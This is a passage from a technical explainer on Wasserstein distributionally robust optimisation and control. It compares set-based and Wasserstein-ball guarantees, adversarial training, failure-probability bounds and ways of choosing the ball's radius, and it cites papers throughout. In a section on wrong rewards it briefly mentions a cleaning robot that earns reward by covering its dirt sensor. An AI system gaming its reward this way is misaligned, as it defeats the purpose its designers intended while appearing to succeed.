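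The bound can also be loose. Gao and Kleywegt consider the cost max(1 − w², 0) with one sample at 0. The cost is highest at 0, so the worst-case average is 1 for every radius r. But the cost's slope reaches 2 in magnitude near w = 1, so the Lipschitz bound is 1 + 2r. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) uses a weaker requirement that limits only the slopes of lines from the samples to other points. Here those slopes are at most 1 in magnitude, which improves the bound to 1 + r, still above the true value of 1. Peyré (2025) explains in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that the bound is exact over all costs with Lipschitz constant L taken together, but a particular cost may never reach it.

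### The order has to suit the cost

An order-1 Wasserstein ball gives no useful guarantee for a quadratic cost, which has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit. With a sample at 0 and a cost of w², for example, moving probability m by a distance r/m uses the ball's full radius r, because m × r/m = r, and adds m × (r/m)² = r²/m to the average cost. This increase grows without limit as m shrinks, so the worst-case average cost is infinite for every positive radius.

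The same happens with the coin. The average cost is 1.67, and moving 1% of the probability from +1 to +51 raises it by about 43. Moving only 0.01% from +1 to +5,001 raises it by about 4,200. Both changes stay within the order-1 ball of radius ½.

With order 2, the budget limits m × distance², so probability m can move a distance of at most r/√m. Starting from 0, this adds m × r²/m = r² to the cost, whatever m is. Starting from the coin, it adds (5/3)(r² + 2r√m), which is largest when all of the probability moves, not when a little of it moves a long way. The worst case therefore stays at 3.75.

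Gao and Kleywegt compare how fast the cost grows far from the samples with how fast d^p grows. If the cost grows faster, the worst-case average is infinite for any positive radius. The order p must therefore be at least 1 for a cost that grows linearly and at least 2 for a quadratic one. Quadratic costs are standard in control, so the order-2 ball is common there.

Order 2 has a convenient bound of its own, which plays the same role as the Lipschitz bound. If √J has Lipschitz constant L, the argument in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* gives

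√(worst-case average) ≤ √(nominal average) + r × L

The proof applies Minkowski's inequality, a triangle inequality for averages, to the transport plan. For the single gust, √J is √(5/3) |w|, so the right-hand side is √(5/3) × 1.5. Squaring it gives a bound of 3.75, which is exact in this case.

Another way to keep the bound finite is to limit the disturbances. If no gust can exceed B in size, the order-1 worst case for the coin is (5/3)(1 + (B + 1)/2), which is 5 for B = 3 and about 10.8 for B = 10. The bound then depends mostly on B, which defines an admissible set in the sense of the previous section. Raising the order also has a drawback. For the same radius, the order-2 ball is smaller than the order-1 ball, and it leaves out the 1% chance of a gust of +51. If such gusts occur in deployment, an order-2 guarantee with r = ½ does not cover them.

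### Training against penalised shifts

So far the policy has been fixed. To train one, the obvious plan is to minimise the worst-case average over the ball, but for a neural network that is intractable at an arbitrary radius. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, get around this by fixing λ in advance and minimising the remaining term, the average over samples of

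sup over w of [ J(w) − λ d(w, ŵᵢ)² ]

They don't choose a radius. They choose a price, and the radius comes out of the training.

The algorithm repeatedly takes a sample, runs gradient ascent on the bracketed expression to find the worst shift for the given penalty (Sinha and colleagues use 15 gradient steps), and updates the network on the shifted sample. The method is a form of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail. The usual version lets each input move up to a fixed distance, which corresponds to a Wasserstein ball of order infinity. With a penalty on distance instead, samples move far where the loss rises steeply and hardly move elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues report that training takes 5 to 10 times as long as without the shifts, about as long as other adversarial training takes.

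If J is smooth and λ is large enough, the penalty makes the expression curve downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. In the gust example this happens when λ exceeds 5/3. Below that value there is no peak, and for a general network there may be several. A large λ means small shifts, so the method provably finds the worst case only when the shifts are small. This guarantee also requires J to be smooth. Finding the worst shift is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units.

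What they certify follows from the duality theorem. With high probability, the worst-case average over a ball around the true training distribution (not just around the samples) is at most

λ r² + the average of the penalised suprema + a statistical error

and this holds for every radius at once. It is tightest at one of them, the level of robustness reached in training, where r² equals the average squared distance that the samples moved. For the coin with λ fixed at 5, ignoring the statistical error, the certificate is 2.5 + 5r²:

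| Radius r | True worst-case average | Certificate with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

(Sinha and colleagues write ρ for r², so their robustness level of 0.25 is a radius of ½.)

This certificate has two limitations. First, its statistical error term grows with the complexity of the network, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too large for security-critical use. They omit the term when they plot certificates against measured losses. A version without it exists, but it covers only distributions near a particular set of test samples. Second, the certificate requires small shifts. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the penalty they chose for shifting the data made the problem single-peaked for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty, the problem was no longer single-peaked for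 over 10% of them, and they say the method then becomes a heuristic like competing methods.

They also tried the idea in reinforcement learning, on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. During training, an adversary moved the next state to a worse one nearby, subject to a penalty. In 1,000 trials capped at 400 steps, the ordinary and the robust policy both lasted about 400 steps in the original environment and in three easier ones. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary policy lasted 150 steps and the robust one 334. With a pole half as long, they lasted 245 and 400 steps, and with gravity five times as strong, 190 and 399. These are large improvements under physics that neither policy had met in training, but they don't certify the robust policy's performance. Nobody computed the distance between the training environment and the one with the heavy pole, and the adversary looked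 only at the immediate reward. A bound for such a task would need balls around the transition probabilities, since disturbances interact over a whole episode.

### What the ball adds, and whether it is only regularisation

Plain risk minimisation picks the policy with the lowest average cost over the samples. It gives no guarantee for any other distribution, and the policy tends to do worse than expected even when the distribution hasn't changed. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe this as the "optimizer's curse". A decision optimised on one dataset often does worse on a second dataset from the same source, because the search favours whatever happened to suit the first. A Wasserstein bound addresses both problems. If the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution, the bound holds for that distribution, and any remaining radius covers a shift in deployment. *Brenier Meets Adversarial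 Training* (2026) also cites overfitting and sensitivity to shift as reasons to go beyond plain risk minimisation.

A sceptic can object that this is an old method under a new name. By the Lipschitz bound, guarding against an order-1 ball amounts to adding a penalty, r × L, for policies whose cost is sensitive to the disturbance. For some costs the match is exact. Gao and Kleywegt show that, if the cost is linear in the uncertain quantities, the worst-case average equals the nominal average plus r times a norm of the decision, a penalty statisticians have long used to keep regression coefficients small. In the single-gust example, the ball doesn't even change the choice of policy, because every linear policy has a cost proportional to w² and so, for r = ½, a worst case 2.25 times its nominal cost.

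Sinha and colleagues reply that an exact reduction is possible only for a limited class of convex losses and distances. Later work extended the connection, mostly as a bound or an approximation. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version for orders above 1, called variation regularisation, which multiplies the radius by the typical size of the cost's gradient at the samples instead of by its steepest slope anywhere. For the coin, the root-mean-square gradient is 10/3, so the penalty at r = ½ is 5/3. Adding it to the nominal 5/3 gives 3.33. The true worst case is 3.75, and the difference of 0.42 is (5/3)r², which is negligible only when r is small.

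That leftover can determine which policy is better. For example, in another task with the same training gusts of ±1, policy A has a cost of 2 for every gust w, while policy B, tuned to the training gusts, has a cost of 1 + 10(|w| − 1)². Risk minimisation selects B, whose average training cost is 1. A penalty on the gradient at the samples also selects B, because B's cost is flat there. A penalty on the Lipschitz constant rules out B at every radius, because the slope of its cost is unbounded. Over the order-2 ball of radius r, B has a worst-case expected cost of 1 + 10r², so B is better for radii below about 0.32 and A is better above that. At r = ½, the worst-case cost is 3.5 for B and 2 for A.

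Even where the reduction is exact, the penalty has a meaning that an ordinary regulariser lacks. Its weight is a distance, in the same units as the gusts, and the penalised cost is a proved bound for every distribution within that distance. Engineers normally tune the weight of a regulariser until the test scores look good.

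## What each guarantee leaves uncovered

The two guarantees are easiest to compare with a single gust and a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the point on the line starts at its target and one gust w hits it. In training, the gust is −0.5 or +0.5 with equal probability. Walls stand 1 unit away on each side, so the episode fails if |w| ≥ 1. The policy cannot react before the gust arrives, so the gust alone decides the outcome.

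One engineer chooses the admissible set W = [−0.8, 0.8]. No gust in W causes a collision with a wall, so the probability of failure is zero for every distribution on W. The guarantee covers a deployment in which every gust is 0.79, even though no gust of that size occurred in training. It does not cover a gust of 0.81, which would be harmless, or one of 1.2, which would cause a collision.

Another engineer chooses a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 around the training coin. The highest failure probability in that ball is 10% if the Wasserstein order is 1, 1% if it is 2, and zero if it is infinite.

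### How likely failure can become inside a ball

These percentages come from a short argument. Let D be the distance from the nearest training gust to the nearest gust that causes failure, here 0.5. Take any distribution Q in the ball and let m be its probability of failure. A transport plan that turns the training distribution into Q has to move probability m into the failure region, and all of it travels at least D. The average of distance^p under the plan is therefore at least m D^p. Since Q is in the ball, the best plan has an average of at most r^p, so

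m ≤ (r / D)^p

With r/D = 0.1, this gives 10% for order 1 and 1% for order 2. The argument works in any number of dimensions and for any policy, if one can find D.

This is Markov's inequality applied to the distance moved. The inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it is sharp, because a distribution with only two values attains it. The bound here is sharp too. At order 1, the worst-case distribution leaves 90% of the probability where it was and moves the other 10% exactly 0.5, onto the walls.

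When the training gusts lie at different distances from failure, the bound is pessimistic, because it treats all of them as if they were the nearest one. For order 1, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, state the exact answer, which is to move the nearest samples first until the budget runs out, as in the earlier example with ten gusts. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) uses duality to cover other orders:

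worst-case probability of failure = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ r^p + average of max(0, 1 − λ Dᵢ^p) }

where Dᵢ is the distance from sample i to failure. For the coin, both distances are D, the best λ is 1/D^p, and the formula reduces to (r/D)^p. If the training distribution is continuous, the worst-case probability is simply the training probability of landing within a certain distance of the failure region. For example, if the training gusts are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, that distance is 0.548 for order 1 and radius 0.05. About 9.5% of training gusts come that close, and the worst case pushes them all to a wall.

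Chen and colleagues study problems in which the engineer fixes the acceptable probability of failure, ε, and requires it to hold throughout the ball. Solving the bound for D shows how far from failure every training gust must be, D = r / ε^(1/p). For the radius of 0.05:

| Acceptable probability of failure | Distance needed, order 1 | Distance needed, order 2 | Distance needed, order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
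| 10% | 0.5 | 0.16 | more than 0.05 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.5 | more than 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.6 | more than 0.05 |
| One in a million | 50,000 | 50 | more than 0.05 |

An order-1 ball is therefore poorly suited to certifying that failures are very rare, unless its radius is tiny. Certifying a failure probability of 0.1% without moving the walls would require shrinking the radius from 0.05 to 0.0005.

### Why neither guarantee implies the other

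If the gust is always 0.79, its distribution is at order-1 Wasserstein distance 0.79 from the training distribution, because half of the probability moves 0.29, from +0.5, and the other half moves 1.29, from −0.5. This distance is almost sixteen times the radius of the Wasserstein ball.

A larger ball does not fix this. A radius of 0.5 already allows both training gusts to move onto the walls, so the bound on the probability of failure is 100%. The same happens at higher orders, where the distance to "always 0.79" is 0.93 for order 2 and 1.29 for order infinity, both above 0.5. No Wasserstein ball around this coin can include "always 0.79" and still give a failure bound below 100%, because the distance counts every movement, harmful or not. Moving a gust by 1.29, from −0.5 to 0.79, is harmless, while moving one by 0.5, from +0.5 to the wall, causes failure.

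Conversely, no bounded set covers all the rare, very large gusts that an order-1 ball admits. Here, moving 0.1% of the probability from +0.5 to +50.5 uses the whole budget of 0.05. Because of such gusts, the theory in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* generally needs an order above 1 or a bounded set of disturbances, except when disturbances enter linearly. An order-2 ball also admits these gusts, but a gust of a given size has to be rarer. W can't be enlarged to include them, because any W that includes a gust of 1 also includes a failure, so the guarantee can't be certified.

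Here is how the two certificates (the set [−0.8, 0.8], and the order-1 ball of radius 0.05) apply to six possible deployments:

| Gust in deployment | Set-based guarantee | Wasserstein guarantee | Actual probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.54 or +0.54, equally likely | zero | at most 10% | zero |
| 0.79 every time | zero | not covered | zero |
| −0.5 or +0.5, but +50.5 in 0.1% of episodes | not covered | at most 10% | 0.1% |
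| −0.9 or +0.9, equally likely | not covered | not covered | zero |
| −1 or +1, equally likely | not covered | not covered | 100% |
| 1.2 every time | not covered | not covered | 100% |

A steady slope, a worn tyre or a heavier load produces the kind of change in the second row. The change in the third row is more like a collision or a brief sensor fault. If an engineer expects one kind and certifies against the other, the proof may be correct, but it doesn't cover the expected change.

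A Wasserstein ball arguably contains many distributions that nobody expects to meet, including those with a tiny probability of an enormous gust. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) proposes to exclude irrelevant distributions by imposing several transport constraints at once instead of a single limit on the overall distance. This would make the bound less pessimistic, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover "always 0.79", because the change only removes distributions from the ball.

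### Where the two meet

A set-based guarantee holds for every distribution on W, so it is also a distributional guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues call the collection of all these distributions a support-only ambiguity set, and note that the highest average cost over it equals the highest cost of any single disturbance in W. The distribution that puts all its probability on the worst disturbance in W has this average cost.

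An engineer who trusts both descriptions can combine them by considering only distributions that lie in the ball and are supported on W = [−0.8, 0.8]. In the single-gust episode with k = ½, the cost is (5/3)w², and its training average is 0.42. Over the order-1 ball of radius 0.05, the worst-case average is infinite because the cost is quadratic. Over all distributions on W it is 1.07, and over the distributions that satisfy both conditions it is 0.53. This combined bound rises with the radius until it reaches 1.07 at r = 0.3, where both training gusts can move to the ends of W. At larger radii it stays at 1.07, because only the set limits it.

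The two kinds of guarantee are most alike when the Wasserstein ball has order infinity. The Wasserstein distance of order infinity between two distributions is the largest distance that any probability has to move under the best transport plan. Kuhn and colleagues emphasise that the amount of probability that moves is irrelevant. Even if only one gust in a million were +50.5, the deployment distribution would be 50 away from the training coin.

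Xie, Zhang and Ahmed (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems*, write this ball as the set of all distributions that one gets by moving each sample by at most r. (More precisely, the probability of one sample may also spread out within distance r of it.) Finding the worst case then needs no trade-off between samples, since they do not share a budget. Peyré proves that

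worst-case average = average over the samples of the highest cost within distance r of that sample

So each sample has its own small admissible set, and the guarantee averages the set-based bounds over the samples. For the coin with r = 0.05, these sets are [−0.55, −0.45] and [0.45, 0.55]. Neither contains a failure, so the bound on the probability of failure is zero. The bound stays at zero for every radius below 0.5 and jumps to 100% at 0.5, where both sets reach the walls.

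The union of these small sets is also an admissible set, but the set-based guarantee over it gives a different bound on the average cost. Suppose the cost is how far the gust pushes the point to the right, and zero for a push to the left. The set-based bound is 0.55, while the order-infinity bound is 0.275 because half of the probability has to stay near −0.5, where the cost is zero. If either bound on the probability of failure is zero, so is the other. When no distribution in the order-infinity ball allows failure, no gust in the union causes it, so every distribution on the union is safe. This includes "always 0.55", which is far outside the ball, at distance 1.05 from the coin.

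*Mean Robust Optimization* (2022) connects the two families by grouping the samples into clusters and drawing the Wasserstein ball around the cluster centres. With as many clusters as samples, this is the usual Wasserstein problem. With a single cluster, the coin's distribution becomes a point at 0, and the order-infinity ball of radius 0.8 around it contains exactly the distributions on [−0.8, 0.8]. The first engineer's set-based guarantee is therefore an order-infinity guarantee with the training data replaced by their mean.

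*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses order-infinity balls and sets the radius from calibration samples, so that the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. The radius must cover the largest movement that has any probability, so it may have to be very large if rare gusts can be very large.

The claim that neither guarantee implies the other has an exception, because the argument for it relied on W being bounded. A bound on the l2 gain holds for disturbances of any size, so it also gives a guarantee over an order-2 ball. For k = ½, the total cost is at most 5 times the energy of the disturbance, so the average cost is at most 5 times the average of w². A distribution within order-2 distance 0.05 of the coin has a root-mean-square gust of at most 0.5 + 0.05, by a moment bound that *Continuous-Time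 Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* also uses. The average cost is therefore at most 5 × 0.55², or about 1.51. This is about three times the exact worst case of 0.50, because the gain describes a long steady push and here there is only one gust.

### Every episode, or the average of many

A set-based guarantee bounds the cost of each episode, whereas a Wasserstein guarantee bounds an average. Suppose a Wasserstein guarantee limits the probability of hitting a wall to 10%, and this bound is tight. An agent that runs one episode then has a 10% chance of hitting a wall, and a crash would not violate the guarantee. If a thousand agents each run one episode, and each faces a distribution in the Wasserstein ball, the expected number of failures is at most 100. This holds even if the gusts they face are dependent, because expectations add.

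The bound does not describe how failures cluster. If the thousand gusts are independent and each agent has a 10% chance of failure, usually between 80 and 120 agents will fail, and an operator can plan for that. If all the agents stand in the same field and the same gust hits them all, there is a 10% chance that all thousand fail and a 90% chance that none does. The bound is the same in both cases because the expected number of failures is 100 in each.

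The bound also does not protect each agent equally. Suppose 900 of the agents work at sites with the training gusts, and 100 work at a windy site where the gust is always −1 or +1, so they fail every time. Pooled over all sites, the gust distribution is the training coin with 10% of its probability moved outwards by 0.5. Its order-1 distance from the training distribution is 0.05, which is inside the ball, and the fleet's failure rate is exactly the certified 10%. The windy site's distribution alone is at distance 0.5, outside the ball. A certificate for the pooled distribution does not bound the failure rate of any particular agent, so the engineer has to specify which distribution the ball is supposed to contain.

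Repeated use causes a similar problem. An agent that runs one episode a day, with an independent 10% chance of failure each time, has a 52% chance of failing within a week. Without independence, one can only add the daily bounds, and their sum reaches 100% after ten days. The set-based certificate doesn't weaken with repeated use. If it guarantees zero failures per episode, it also guarantees zero for a thousand agents over a thousand days, as long as every gust stays in W. If the gusts leave W, the certificate doesn't limit how many agents fail at once.

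Each guarantee can give a weaker version of what the other one offers. Markov's inequality uses a bound on the average cost to limit how many episodes can be expensive. If the average is at most 0.50, no more than 10% of episodes can cost 5 or more. The inequality does not limit how bad those episodes are. The order-2 ball of radius 0.05 contains a distribution in which one gust in a million has size 50.5, and that episode costs about 4,250. A set-based bound still has some value if W covers most but not all of the gusts. Kuhn and colleagues note that, if W contains a fraction 1 − ε of the probability, all but a fraction ε of episodes cost no more than the worst cost over W. If 99.9% of the deployment gusts lie in [−0.8, 0.8], at most one episode in a thousand fails. The engineer then needs to estimate a probability, which the set-based approach was supposed to avoid.

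Which bound is more useful depends on who bears the loss. A company that repairs its own warehouse robots mostly cares about its total losses over the year. A passenger in an automated vehicle cares mostly about their own journey, which can go badly even if the average loss across all journeys is low.

### Changes that are not disturbances

Both guarantees let w vary and keep everything else fixed, including the cost J and the meaning of the policy's inputs. They measure w by its size or by its distance from the training values. This works for gusts because gusts of similar size have similar effects. For some other changes, the size of w has little to do with the harm, and neither guarantee covers them unless an engineer finds a way to include them in the problem formulation.

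**A new task.** If the target moves and the gusts stay the same, the deployment distribution is at distance zero from the training distribution and w is as small as before. The bounds still hold, but for the old target. In the example on the line, an engineer can account for this change exactly. The policy with k = ½ keeps steering to the old target, so if the new one is s units to the right, the effect is a constant push of −s/2 on the position relative to the new target. Enlarging the admissible set by s/2 therefore covers the change. This works because the new task is the old one shifted sideways. If the new task were to stop at a moving line, or to carry something without spilling it, no push of any size would represent the difference.

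The meaning of an observation can change while its distribution stays the same. Suppose a robot drives through a gate when a lamp is green, but after a repair, green means that the gate is closing. If the lamp is green half of the time both before and after the repair, the distribution of lamp readings is unchanged, as with the mirrored camera that Wibowo and colleagues describe, yet the robot is now wrong every time it sees green. Conversely, a dimmer camera changes every pixel value, which is a large change in any norm, but may not affect any decision.

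To encode such a change, the engineer has to describe how observations relate to what happens next. Robust reinforcement learning does part of this by drawing the ball around the transition probabilities, so a change in what follows "green, drive on" does alter the distribution that the ball constrains. The size of the change depends on the distance the engineer assigns between "through the gate" and "hit the gate", and a ball wide enough to include the repaired lamp also includes a collision at every other gate. Averaging can hide changes here too. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2019 method that limits the expected distance from the reference transition model, which allows the dynamics to change completely in situations that carry little weight in the expectation.

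When the size of a change has no meaning, Gao and Kleywegt suggest a distance that is 0 if two values are identical and 1 otherwise. The Wasserstein distance is then the total variation distance, which here is the fraction of episodes that would have to change. With a radius of 0.05, up to 5% of episodes may be replaced with anything, and the probability of failure is at most 5% if it was zero in training. Gao and Kleywegt describe the resulting decisions as rather conservative. This guarantee could cover a lamp that is occasionally wrong, but if the lamp is wrong in every episode, the distance is 1, and a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution.

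**A wrong reward.** Both guarantees bound J, so a tight bound is of little use if J does not measure what the engineer cares about. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when its sensor detects no dirt can earn a high reward by covering the sensor, under every disturbance in W and every distribution in the ball.

Some uncertainty about the cost can be included in the uncertainty set. Peyré mentions Wasserstein sets around rewards as well as around transition probabilities. Suppose the cost of a step on the line is x² + c u², and the engineer knows only that the right weight c is between 1 and 4. With k = ½, the cost is then at most 2x² per step instead of 1.25x², and for repeated gusts up to 1 the set-based bound rises from 5 to 8. This works because the engineer knew which number was in doubt. It would not help if people sometimes stood at x = 0.3 and the cost had no term for hitting them,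 because c only changes the weight on u².

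## Setting the size of the set and the radius of the ball

The examples so far have taken the admissible set W and the radius r as given. Engineers can estimate part of each from data but have to assume the rest.

### A radius from samples

Suppose an engineer records 100 gusts from the training coin, which is fair, and 58 of them are +1. A transport plan turns the recorded distribution into the true one by moving 8% of the probability from +1 to −1. The Wasserstein distance between the two is therefore 0.16 in order 1 and √(0.08 × 2²), about 0.57, in order 2. To be 95% sure that the order-2 distance is at most ½, the engineer needs about 250 gusts. Reducing that bound to ¼ requires about 3,900 gusts, or 16 times as many.

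Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove a general bound of this kind for independent samples. If the disturbance has k components, with k > 4, the bound for order 2 is

probability that the distance exceeds r ≤ C exp(−c N r^k), for r ≤ 1

The constants C and c depend on k and on how quickly very large disturbances become rare. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* sets the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability β and solves for the radius:

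r = ( log(C/β) / (c N) )^(1/k)

With probability at least 1 − β, a ball of this radius around the samples contains the distribution that produced them. For k below 4, the exponent is ¼ instead of 1/k, which matches the factor of 16 for the coin. At k = 4, the formula has an extra logarithm.

The table gives the factor by which the number of samples has to grow to halve the radius, according to these bounds:

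| Components of the disturbance | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about a million | about a million |

A better proof would not remove the dependence on dimension. Fournier and Guillin consider disturbances distributed uniformly over a cube. In ten dimensions, a cube that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis divides into 1,024 cells of side 1. With 1,024 samples, about 37% of the cells contain no sample, so their probability has to be transported from samples in other cells. With cells of side ½, an average of one sample per cell requires about a million samples.

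Raising the confidence level increases the radius comparatively little, because β appears only inside the logarithm. With C = 1 and ten components, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence increases the radius by 9%. The number of time steps also has a small effect. If the disturbance has a different distribution at each of T steps, with separate samples for each, all T balls have to contain their distributions at once, so each ball may fail with probability of only about β/T. This replaces log(C/β) with roughly log(CT/β). For T = 1,000, β = 5% and C = 1, the radius grows by 13% with ten components and by 35% with one component.

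If the distribution is the same at every step, one dataset and one ball are enough, and the radius does not depend on the horizon T. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (Yang, 2018) proves this for discounted costs over an infinite horizon, where a radius that suffices for one step suffices for all of them.

There are three practical obstacles to using the formula:

- **The constants.** They depend on the tails of the distribution that the engineer is trying to estimate. Yang notes that values taken from the proof are often conservative, and suggests bootstrapping or cross-validation (resampling the data, or holding some of it back) instead.
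- **Heavy tails.** The formula assumes that large disturbances become rare very quickly. Gaussian gusts just miss the order-2 condition, although Fournier and Guillin have a slightly weaker bound that covers them. If the probability of a gust larger than t falls only like 1/t³, the order-2 distance shrinks no faster than N^(−1/6), so even with one component, halving it takes 64 times the data. The cause is that N samples often contain none of the largest gusts.
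- **Dependence.** Successive gusts in the log of one robot are rarely independent, and a thousand readings from one windy afternoon may be worth only a few independent ones. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds on the average distance to some dependent sequences, but leave the high-probability version for later work.

### When the ball need not contain the distribution

A ball that contains the true distribution gives a valid bound on the cost, but a ball that doesn't contain it can give one too. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* does not make this point, but illustrates it with a simulated power grid that has ten generators. The disturbance has ten components, and the controller has ten samples of it, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. Over 10,000 simulations, the share of datasets for which the certified bound held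 rose steeply as the radius increased to about 0.003 and then levelled off, so the paper suggests that radius as a reasonable choice.

A ball of radius 0.003 cannot contain the Gaussian, because Shannon's bound on how well a few points can represent a Gaussian implies that every distribution on ten points is at least 0.25 away from it. The small radius can still work because the policy is linear and the cost is quadratic, so the average cost depends only on the mean and covariance of the disturbance, which are much easier to estimate than the whole distribution. But the concentration theorem does not justify this radius, and it may be far too small for a different policy or cost.

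For a single policy fixed in advance, an engineer can average the cost over test runs instead of using a ball. If the cost lies between 0 and B, then with 95% confidence the true average exceeds the average over 1,000 independent runs by at most 0.04B, whatever the dimension. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to policies trained on the same data.

Using no radius is risky when the data also determine the policy. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, constructs a small decision process in which an engineer treats the samples as the true distribution, finds the best policy for them and predicts its cost. The real cost stays within the prediction only half of the time for any odd number of samples, and at most 75% of the time for any even number. With a suitable radius, the certified cost bounds the real cost from above for all starting states at once,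 with whatever confidence the engineer chooses. The proof assumes independent disturbances and bounded costs, which excludes the cost x² + u² on the whole real line.

### Sampling error and real shift

The concentration radius covers only the error from having few samples. Its derivation assumes that disturbances in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training.

A radius set this way shrinks as the engineer collects more training data, so the guarantee covers less shift. With 3,900 recorded gusts and r = ¼, the ball very probably contains the training coin. If it does, it cannot contain a deployment in which the gust is −1 or +2, because that distribution is 0.71 from the coin and every distribution in the ball is within 0.5 of the coin. With unlimited data, the ball contains only the training distribution.

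The radius must cover the sum of the sampling error and the distribution shift. If the samples are within ε of the training distribution and the deployment distribution is within s of it, then the deployment distribution is within ε + s of the samples, by the triangle inequality. An engineer who allows ½ for sampling error and expects a shift of ½ therefore needs a radius of 1, which raises the bound in the single-gust example from 3.75 to 6.67. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) uses one radius for both sampling error and moderate shift, on the condition that the ball contains the true test distribution, which the training data cannot confirm.

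Ramani also bounds the loss when the condition fails. Let the excess cost be the difference between the robust policy's cost in deployment and the lowest cost that any policy could achieve there. If the ball of radius r contains the training distribution, then

excess cost ≤ (2r + s) × K

where s is the distance between the training and deployment distributions (in a metric that never exceeds the order-1 Wasserstein distance), and K depends on the costs, the dynamics and the discount factor α, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by α^t. The term in r vanishes as data accumulate and r shrinks. The term in s does not depend on the number of samples or on the radius. Ramani cites a result that, in general, no method can push the error below the distance between the two distributions without further assumptions.

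The bound is probably too loose to use as a certificate. For α = 0.9, K is at least 1,000 times the highest step cost. A discounted run can cost at most 10 times the highest step cost, so no policy can have an excess cost above that, and the bound gives new information only if 2r + s is below 0.01.

### A radius for the shift

An engineer who wants a guarantee under real shift has to assume a value for s, measure it on deployment data, or tune it.

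Assuming a radius is easiest when the distance has a physical meaning. Adding a steady push of 0.3 to every gust shifts the distribution by exactly 0.3 in every order. Making the gusts 20% stronger shifts the coin by 0.2, and both changes together shift it by 0.36 in order 2. An engineer can list plausible deployments and use the largest distance as the radius. The ball then also includes every unlisted distribution that is no farther away. If the list were complete, the engineer could test the policy on each item and would not need the ball.

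It is often more informative to ask instead how large a shift the policy tolerates. In the single-gust example, the worst-case average cost is (5/3)(1 + r)², so if an average cost of 5 is acceptable, r can be as large as 0.73. Someone who knows the site can then judge whether a shift of 0.73 is plausible. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) treats the radius as this kind of sensitivity parameter in a statistical test that uses data from an outside source. It proves that, for an outcome that can take any real value, the largest shift in the mean over an order-1 ball equals the radius, so a radius of 0.1 allows the mean to shift by up to 0.1.

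Once the policy is in use, the engineer can set the radius by computing the distance between deployment samples and training samples and adding a concentration radius for the new samples. The computed distance is not zero even without any shift. Two sets of 100 flips of the same fair coin are typically about 0.1 apart in order 1 and almost 0.5 apart in order 2. This makes small shifts hard to detect, especially with many components. The engineer also has to deploy the policy before its certificate is complete.

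Yang tests the effect of the radius on a problem in which an investor splits wealth between consumption, a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's return is Gaussian, with mean 1.08 and standard deviation 0.1, and the policy is computed from only a few sampled returns. As the radius grew, the cost under the true distribution first fell and then rose, because the policy relied too much on its samples when the radius was too small and was too cautious when it was too large. With 20 samples, the best radius was about 0.02. With 10 samples, the robust policy's cost was 8% lower than that of a policy that treated the samples as the full distribution, and the gap narrowed with more samples. For this comparison, Yang chose the radius with the lowest out-of-sample cost, which an investor could not compute exactly without knowing the true distribution.

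The training and test returns in this experiment come from the same Gaussian, so the best radius, 0.02, accounts only for sampling error. If the average return fell from 1.08 to 1.00 in deployment, the distance would be 0.08, four times that radius.

A radius of 0.02 is too small for a certificate. With 20 samples, the sample mean differs from the true mean by more than 0.02 in 37% of datasets. The Wasserstein distance is at least the difference between the means, so the true distribution is outside the ball in at least 37% of datasets. A radius that gives good average performance is usually smaller than one that supports a proof, so an engineer who tunes for performance should not quote the resulting bound as a guarantee.

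Cross-validation that splits the training data at random also gives no information about shift, because the held-back part comes from the same distribution. Holding back whole environments, such as one site or one season, gives some information, provided the next environment differs no more than the held-back ones do.

Some methods learn the radius as well as the centre of the ball. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, points out that the centre does not have to be the recorded data. It can be a forecast, as long as the ball contains the true distribution with the desired probability. One model predicts the distribution and another predicts how far off the forecast is. Guo then calibrates the radius with a split-conformal procedure. Such procedures hold back part of the data, record the error in each held-back case, and use a high quantile of those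 errors as the margin for the next case. In Guo's experiments, which include portfolios and distribution shifts, learned and calibrated balls could improve reliability, but they did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions. The standard conformal guarantee also requires that the held-back cases and the future ones be interchangeable, and a shift violates this. (Guo notes that versions for drifting data exist, with different guarantees.)

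### Estimating the admissible set

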